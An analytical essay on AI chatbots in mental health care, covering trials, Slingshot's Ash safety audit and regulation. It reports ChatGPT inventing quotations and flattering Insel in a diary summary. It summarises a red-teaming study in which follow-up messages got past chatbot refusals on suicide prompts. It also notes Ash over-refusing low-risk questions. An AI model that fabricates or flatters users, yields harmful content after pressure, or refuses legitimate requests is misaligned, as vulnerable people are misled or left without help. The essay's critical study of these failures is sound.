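Insel cites a study by RAND, a research organisation, in which 92.7 percent of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful. Such ratings have limits, as the psychologist Robert Levenson explains in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, because a person can greatly enjoy talking to a therapy bot without any reduction in symptoms.

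### What ChatGPT made of Insel's diary

Insel has experienced this gap between liking an answer and getting a good one, as he described in an essay for his newsletter that MindSite News republished. He had begun a diary for his grandchildren and kept it for twelve years. In 2025 he uploaded all 266 pages to ChatGPT in ten parts and asked for the diary's themes. ChatGPT produced a 1,400-word summary called “The Evolving Self”, which described a journey “from urgency to grace” and a man of “resilient curiosity”.

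Insel was so flattered by the summary that he took a full day to see that it was “utter nonsense”. None of its supporting quotations appeared in the diary, and it left out much of what he had written, including mundane notes and anxious passages about ageing. When he asked for an analysis of 2014 and 2015 alone, he got essentially the same conclusion, that he had reached serenity, though the first summary had placed this about a decade later. The summary also gave the wrong length for the diary, 1,500 pages, an error he did not remark on.

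Insel concluded that ChatGPT had gone beyond flattery and worked out what he wanted to hear, but his own test suggests a simpler explanation. ChatGPT gave the same analysis for two years of his diary as for twelve, so the analysis may have depended very little on what he wrote, and a story of growth from ambition to wisdom would please most people his age. This was also only one trial with one model, and dividing the text into ten parts may have made the task harder. The experiment shows more about readers than about models, since even an experienced psychiatrist was fooled for a day.

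Insel said that ChatGPT can affirm and label a person's feelings, but that therapy also means “sitting with discomfort”. Fortune describes research from 2026 that supports him, in which leading models still had trouble recognising when a user needed pushback rather than reassurance.

Insel thought purpose-built chatbots might learn to challenge people as well as engage them, and gave Ash as an example. He said Slingshot, the company he advises, trained Ash with 100,000 hours of psychotherapy. He admitted that his hopes amounted to "a lot of maybes".

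### Therabot and the evidence from trials

The strongest evidence for purpose-built chatbots comes from Therabot, which the psychiatrist Michael Heinz has been developing at Dartmouth with Nicholas Jacobson since 2019. Their first aim was to reduce disparities in access to care, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, where they work. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Therabot as the first generative AI chatbot of its kind with clinical results from a published trial.

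Heinz and colleagues published the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks (106 people) or join a waiting list (104 people). They followed both groups for four more weeks, as Perlis (2026) describes in a teaching summary.

After four weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Researchers often express such differences as an effect size, the gap between groups measured in standard deviations, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Heinz and colleagues reported effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms.

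Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. This is evidence, at least over four weeks, against Insel's 2023 view that engagement usually needs a human. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and nobody has shown that Therabot would do as well unsupervised.

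A waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting no help, and almost any attention might have done them some good. Jacobson himself writes that the standard should ultimately be proven treatment from human providers, and that a waiting list suits only an early trial. But a waiting list is partly the right test for Insel's argument, because it resembles the situation of people who would otherwise get nothing. It doesn't show whether Therabot works better than a self-help book or an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, which these people could also have.

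The pooled results are much weaker. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* cites a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced depression and anxiety, with effect sizes of 0.26 and 0.19 respectively. If scores vary about as much as they did in the Therabot trial, 0.26 is roughly 1.5 points on the 27-point PHQ-9. The benefits were greatest after eight weeks, and no substantial effect remained at the three-month follow-up.

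Most of these trials must have tested older chatbots, although the review discusses them under generative AI. The meta-analysis appeared in 2024, before the Therabot results. The American Academy collection, published in 2025, states that most of the evidence concerned chatbots without LLMs and that LLM treatments remained “largely untested”. The small pooled effect is therefore a poor estimate of what newer chatbots can do, and it can't be used as evidence that they work.

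The two kinds of chatbot are easy to confuse. One study in the review was the 2017 trial of Woebot, which followed decision trees and used replies that people had written in advance, but the review calls the chatbot generative. Researchers assigned 70 students to two weeks with Woebot or to an electronic book on depression from NIMH, Insel's old agency. Depression fell in the chatbot group but not among the readers. Among students who finished the study, anxiety fell in both groups.

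Newer studies add little so far. In a pilot trial, 124 people used either a chatbot or a nurse hotline, with comparable results for anxiety and depression. But only 41 people in the hotline group completed both questionnaires, compared with 62 in the chatbot group. A trial this small could also easily miss a real difference. The review calls this chatbot generative, but it mistakenly said the same of Woebot, so the label needs checking.

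Slingshot and researchers at New York University studied about 300 users of Ash and found that their depression, anxiety and loneliness decreased, according to a STAT report quoted by ClearHealthCosts (2026). The study had no randomised control group. People often start using a support app when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway.

The August 2026 review notes that trials have compared chatbots with waiting lists, information or educational apps, but not with therapy from expert clinicians. Companies sponsored several of the trials. Charlotte Blease, who specialises in trial design for digital health products, told KFF Health News that “we don't have any good evidence it works”. Her claim is too sweeping given the Therabot trial, but that trial tested one purpose-built chatbot, and the hundreds of millions of people Insel has in mind mostly use general-purpose ones.

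### Why Woebot closed

Woebot Health withdrew its Woebot app on 30 June 2025, although the app had more published research behind it than most of its rivals. Darcy told STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, and that AI was moving faster than regulators.

Darcy argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that companies claiming to treat depression have to follow an approval process she calls “prohibitively expensive”, with no sure way of getting paid at the end. Companion apps, which offer users a friend or partner, can claim to relieve loneliness without FDA approval, because loneliness is not a diagnosis. She fears that careful developers will either stop seeking approval or lose to less principled competitors.

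This is a founder's explanation of why her own company closed. Another explanation is that by 2025 Woebot's scripted replies had to compete with free chatbots that could talk about anything. Both explanations count against Insel's hope that well-tested, purpose-built products will win. He had argued in 2023 that the lack of a suitable regulatory framework hurt developers as well as patients, and Woebot is a better example of this than any he gave at the time.

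### Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, rejects her colleagues' argument that AI is necessary because “there are no people for these jobs”. In the American Academy collection, she replies that the money now going into AI could “train an army of mental health professionals” and rebuild places where communities meet. She thinks the shortage is partly a spending choice, and that people treat it as unavoidable because they assume only technology will get funded.

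Turkle also doubts that a chatbot can do a therapist's job. A therapist aims to develop patients' capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, not necessarily to send them home feeling less lonely. A program has no body and no fear of illness or death, so she thinks it can only perform empathy, and people may come to accept the performance as enough. Four weeks of symptom scores would not reveal that loss. Darcy answers that a purpose-built chatbot uses the relationship to bring about psychological change, whereas a companion app sells the relationship itself.

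Insel's best reply on money is in his June 2023 essay, which proposed using AI to help train a new workforce for crisis care and called this perhaps “the best way to scale up”. If that worked, spending on AI would also be spending on people. Insel shares some of Turkle's concerns. He told Darcy that recovery depends on “People, Place and Purpose”, a formula he had learned from a street psychiatrist in Los Angeles, and complained that US health care has no way to pay for any of them.

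But in his reply he defended AI as a training tool, not as a chatbot that replaces a therapist, and he gave no evidence that AI would produce more workers. Better training software doesn't change the low pay and licensing rules that also limit their number. A more direct answer is the access argument that therapists take years to train and many people need help now. It is also far from certain that the venture capital behind products such as Ash would otherwise have paid for social workers. Turkle's objection is strongest where a government or an insurer with a fixed budget must choose between buying a chatbot and hiring staff.

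## Safety testing and the handover to human care

Some people who turn to a chatbot because they can't get a therapist are thinking about suicide. Insel considered the danger to them in his February 2026 column and wrote that a new headline about harm involving a chatbot appeared nearly every week.

### Deaths among users

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its users had conversations that mentioned suicidal plans or intentions, according to the University of Michigan's *AI and mental health*. With 800 million users a week, that comes to 1.2 million people. Insel argued that some users of such a popular product will die by suicide, as some people in outpatient therapy do, so the deaths alone do not show that chatbots are to blame. For him, the question is whether chatbots make things better or worse.

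The arithmetic supports Insel. The US suicide rate is about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If 28 million Americans use ChatGPT for support, as he guessed, and they die by suicide at the national rate, almost 4,000 of them would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect. But nobody would notice 200 extra deaths in a total that large, so the chatbot could still be causing harm. A transcript can also show that a chatbot encouraged a particular person's suicide, whatever its average effect.

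To answer Insel's question, researchers would have to follow two similar groups of people, one that uses chatbots and one that does not, and count the suicide attempts in each. Slingshot's researchers, whose study he relied on, did the easier task of measuring how chatbots reply to signs of risk. They did not find out what happened to the users.

### Red-teaming Ash and its rivals

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash and six general-purpose models by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful answers. They took 30 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drug use from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and ran each one 100 times on every model. After each reply, they sent a second message meant to get past a refusal. The table shows the percentage of replies that another LLM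 judged harmful.

| Model | All topics, first reply | All topics, second reply | Suicide and self-harm, first reply | Suicide and self-harm, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6.2 | 12.3 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.2 | 50.9 | 12.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7 | 33.5 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.1 | 75.7 | 12.7 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
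| GPT-5.1 | 52.0 | 68.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |

Insel reported the first-reply figures as 42 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6 percent for Ash. The gap did not surprise him, since he thinks using a general-purpose model as a therapist is like using a Swiss Army knife for surgery. Ash did better than every rival across all topics. But on suicide and self-harm, the second message raised Ash's rate from 0.4 to 10 percent, which is not significantly different from the rate for Gemini 3 Flash.

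The results also count against Insel's view that safer models arrive every few months. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each gave harmful first replies more than twice as often as GPT-5, the model they replaced.

Insel called the model "ChatGPT 5.2", but the researchers tested it through OpenAI's developer interface, without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT. They also removed Ash's extra safeguards, so the comparison was even, but people using ChatGPT might see a lower rate. The test used only 30 prompts. Running each one 100 times shows how consistently a model responds to that prompt, but not how it would respond to others. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

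A chatbot can also be too cautious. In another test, Stamatis and colleagues used 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. Insel wrote that all the models did well on direct questions, but GPT-5.2 gave direct answers to 56 percent of questions at the second-highest level, while Ash gave none. Ash directly answered only 5 percent of the time at the lowest level, which covered statistics and policy. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly 25 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.2.

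Stamatis and colleagues accept that this could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. Ash did respond directly to 93 percent of requests for advice from someone having suicidal thoughts, more than any rival. But a chatbot meant to lead people to help should be able to tell a worried friend or relative where to find it.

### Twenty thousand real conversations

The Ash app has two layers of protection. The LLM that talks to the user can suggest crisis services. A separate safety classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis services if it confirms a risk of suicide or self-harm.

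To measure how often both layers failed, Slingshot's researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data, and had another LLM judge each one four times. According to Insel's column, the LLM flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had already caught. Psychologists read the other 344 and found a real risk in 80. Ash had suggested crisis services in 77 of those, leaving three failures, all involving self-injury without suicidal intent.

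Insel and Slingshot report a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or three in 800 conversations. But the 800 include 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. If all 456 conversations that the classifier flagged were risky, the total number of risky conversations was 536. The two layers together failed in three of them, or 0.6 percent, and the classifier alone missed 80, or 15 percent.

These figures leave out the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. Insel acknowledged that nobody knew whether the judge had missed any episodes. Slingshot's revised paper adds a partial check. Clinicians who did not know the judge's decisions read 600 conversations picked at random from the full 20,000. They found a risk in six, and Ash had suggested crisis services in all six. From this the researchers calculated, with 95 percent confidence, that Ash fails to respond to a risk in at most 0.5 percent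 of all conversations.

That limit sounds low because most conversations involve no risk. It would still allow 100 failures in 20,000 conversations. Six cases are also weak evidence of how often Ash fails when there is a risk. A system that missed 45 percent of risky conversations would still have about a 3 percent chance of getting six in a row right.

The random sample also suggests that the classifier missed more than 15 percent of the risky conversations. Six in 600 would mean about 200 risky conversations in 20,000, far fewer than 536, so many of the 456 it flagged were probably false alarms. The 80 it missed would then be about 40 percent of the real cases. That estimate is very rough, but even the highest total that fits the sample, about 430, gives a miss rate of 19 percent. Ash's own replies made up for nearly all of these misses. The misses would matter more if a company relied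 on a classifier to decide when to alert a person.

### Who tested Ash, and who praised the results

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. Slingshot was bound to be involved because no other organisation holds these conversations, but it has published neither the transcripts nor the code for its safety systems. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Slingshot AI News & Updates* lists a STAT article in which experts said that Slingshot's first study of Ash offered little clinical proof.

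Insel's ties to Slingshot AI also meant he was not a neutral reader of the results. The company's July 2025 press release, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, named him as a member of its clinical advisory board and quoted him describing Ash as an intervention "trained to deliver high-quality, evidence-based therapy". He disclosed the role in his October 2025 essay, but not in the version of his February column published by MindSite News, which he co-founded, according to *Meet Dr. Thomas “Tom” Insel*. He wrote the column on the day Slingshot released the study, and he called the data "reassuring". Readers needed to know about the connection, even though he reported the main limitation of the data fairly.

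Slingshot has been more cautious on its own website. In its frequently asked questions, which appear in a document the FDA published, the company states that Ash is not a replacement for professional help and "isn't built for crisis situations".

Other researchers have begun to look at chatbots' replies in more detail. The criteria in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) distinguish generally encouraging users to seek support from giving them the name or number of a specific service. Slingshot counted a conversation as a success once crisis services came up. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines what happens when the user turns that suggestion down.

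### The comparison with therapists

Insel admits there is no "apples-to-apples" comparison with human care. As a guide, he cites an older National Academy of Sciences report for the claim that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder. That figure is probably too high. Reviews of death records have generally found that about a third had contact with mental health services in their last year, and about a fifth in their last month. More had seen a primary care doctor, so the share depends partly on what counts as treatment.

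Even an accurate figure would not show how often therapists miss the danger, because it is a share of deaths, not of conversations like Slingshot's 0.38 percent. People in treatment also tend to be more ill than people outside it, so one would expect many deaths among patients even if therapy saved lives. For a fairer comparison, psychologists could read transcripts of therapy sessions and count how often the therapist failed to respond to a sign of risk. The recordings that Insel wants for Telehealth 2.0 would make that possible.

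Insel also wrote that most people who die by suicide deny that they intend to when a clinician asks. People can hide their intentions from a chatbot too. Slingshot's judge and psychologists could only detect a risk that users had put into words, so they would have counted an Ash user who did this as safe. Insel mentions research by the psychologist Matthew Nock in which subtle signs, such as what people pay attention to, revealed a risk that they denied, but Slingshot's audit did not measure such signs.

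### From a phone number to a warm handoff

When a chatbot detects a risk of suicide, it usually shows a link to 988 or a similar service. Insel says this has become the "gold standard" although there is little evidence that it works. Psychological treatments for suicidal thoughts exist, including forms of CBT and dialectical behaviour therapy, but he thinks the difficulty is getting people to them at the right moment. He therefore wants chatbots to make the connection themselves. A chatbot could put the user directly in touch with a crisis service (he calls this a warm handoff), pass them to a navigator who books an appointment, or alert a human when the risk is high.

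His evidence comes from Koko, an online service whose users help one another think differently about stressful situations. In 2019 Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock reported a trial with 39,450 people who had joined Koko in late summer 2017 (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*). Software randomly assigned them to two groups. It also scanned their posts for signs of a crisis, and human moderators decided the doubtful cases. The 1,580 people identified this way all received a list of crisis services.

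The 805 people in the control group then carried on as usual. Koko asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the services, and only about 22 percent said "very likely". The rest could choose a reason for their reluctance from a menu and read a short reply. For example, people who feared that a call would bring the police read that this happens in less than 1 percent of cases. Drapeau later found that it happens in 2 percent.

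Koko followed up several hours later. Among those who answered, the group offered the extra messages reported 23 percent higher use of crisis services. But only 41 percent of participants answered, and the researchers relied on their own reports of what they had done. About 41 percent of those who had told Koko they were not in crisis still reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been in crisis, but people may also have overstated what they did. Morris co-founded Koko, so this study too came partly from inside the company.

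Insel describes a single study in which about a third of users said they would follow through. His description does not match the 2019 trial, and he may have meant a later one that Cohen, Dobias and colleagues ran on social media and reported in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023). *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a planned Dutch trial based on Koko's method. Neither the Koko design nor the Dutch one tests a warm handoff, because people still have to contact the service themselves.

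Many people may not want a chatbot to connect them immediately to a human. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey published in November, participants ranked six possible AI responses to someone who has disclosed suicidal thoughts. Their favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis services. They were divided on an immediate connection to a human, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last.

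The researchers also compared the three responses that kept the conversation going with the three that offered crisis services or a handoff. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the responses offering crisis services or a handoff 1.3 places higher on average. The gap was 0.54 among people who had had suicidal thoughts in that year, and only 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk. The people a handoff is meant for therefore barely preferred it to more conversation. A company that imposed handoffs might drive some of them away, or teach them to hide what they are thinking.

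### Handoffs when clinicians are scarce

A handoff also requires someone available to take over. If Americans make up 16 to 18 percent of ChatGPT's users, as Insel assumed, about 200,000 of the 1.2 million people a week who mention suicidal plans or intentions are American. Even if only one in ten accepted a handoff, that would add 20,000 people a week to services already under strain.

False alarms would add to the load, and they built up quickly in Slingshot's audit. Psychologists checked the September conversations that the classifier had missed but the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so for December the researchers required three flags out of four. That was for 10,000 conversations, a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT handles in a day.

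Warm handoffs to a crisis line are the most practical of Insel's ideas, because crisis lines are open all day, need only a short conversation and can train volunteers. Navigators would help where appointments exist but are hard to find. They can't create appointments, so someone like Anna, the composite patient from Mindstrong, would still wait two weeks. Alerting a person could save a life, but it could also lead to police arriving uninvited, one of the fears that stopped Koko's users from asking for help.

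Britain's National Health Service has tried a version of Insel's "front door", a chatbot that assesses people and refers them for talking therapy. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that did not, covering 42,332 patients. The chatbot could refer people to a public therapy service, whereas an uninsured person in the United States could be assessed in the same way and find no treatment they can afford.

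### Standards and law by late 2026

Insel complained in 2023 about the lack of regulation. In October 2025 he wrote of "a virtual arms race" to deploy generative AI and said that safeguards were needed "yesterday". He is also involved in setting standards through Benchmark Health and AdvocateMH, a start-up listed in his biography that aims to build a marketplace for digital mental health based on quality. Because he advises a company in the industry he would be helping to judge, any standard from either business would need outside scrutiny.

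The best-known safety test, VERA-MH, also comes from a company in the industry. Spring Health (2025), which provides mental health care through employers, supported a council on AI safety and ethics formed that October. The company and the council then released VERA-MH as an open-source test of whether chatbots respond safely to people who may be at risk. Spring Health has promised independent governance with strict conflict-of-interest rules. Its chief executive, April Koh, has also said that the lack of a benchmark had held back AI on the company's own platform. Because the test is open, outsiders can run it themselves, unlike Slingshot's audit.

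Several other groups are working on standards. Torous and the Society of Digital Psychiatry are developing public benchmarks through MindBench.ai. They also want to train digital navigators, a role close to the one Insel describes. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends checking whether each update makes a chatbot better or worse. The decline from GPT-5 to its successors shows why these checks are necessary.

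In August 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA) was also urging federal regulators to issue guidelines and require safety measures such as crisis support, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). It later issued a health advisory calling for systemic solutions to the mental health crisis that go beyond technological stopgaps. Its innovation arm, APA Labs, launched a badge for mental health apps in July 2026, as ICT&health's *New quality mark aims to improve the quality of mental health apps* (2026) reports. The badge can help people choose an app, but most people who seek support from AI use general-purpose chatbots and may never look for a badge.

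Some states have gone further. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, but it allows licensed professionals to use AI for administrative and supporting work. In October California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The law therefore requires a kind of response that Insel considers unproven, though it is hard to argue that a chatbot should offer less. At the federal level, the FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI.

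These efforts have not fixed the imbalance that Darcy complained of. The Society for Digital Mental Health makes a similar complaint about general-purpose chatbots in slides that use Ash as a case study. These chatbots are largely exempt from the rules because companies do not market them as clinical tools. Slingshot decided to withdraw Ash from the UK over concerns that it might break medical device rules, according to a STAT report listed by Distill Intelligence. People there who lost access to Ash could still use ChatGPT for the same problems.
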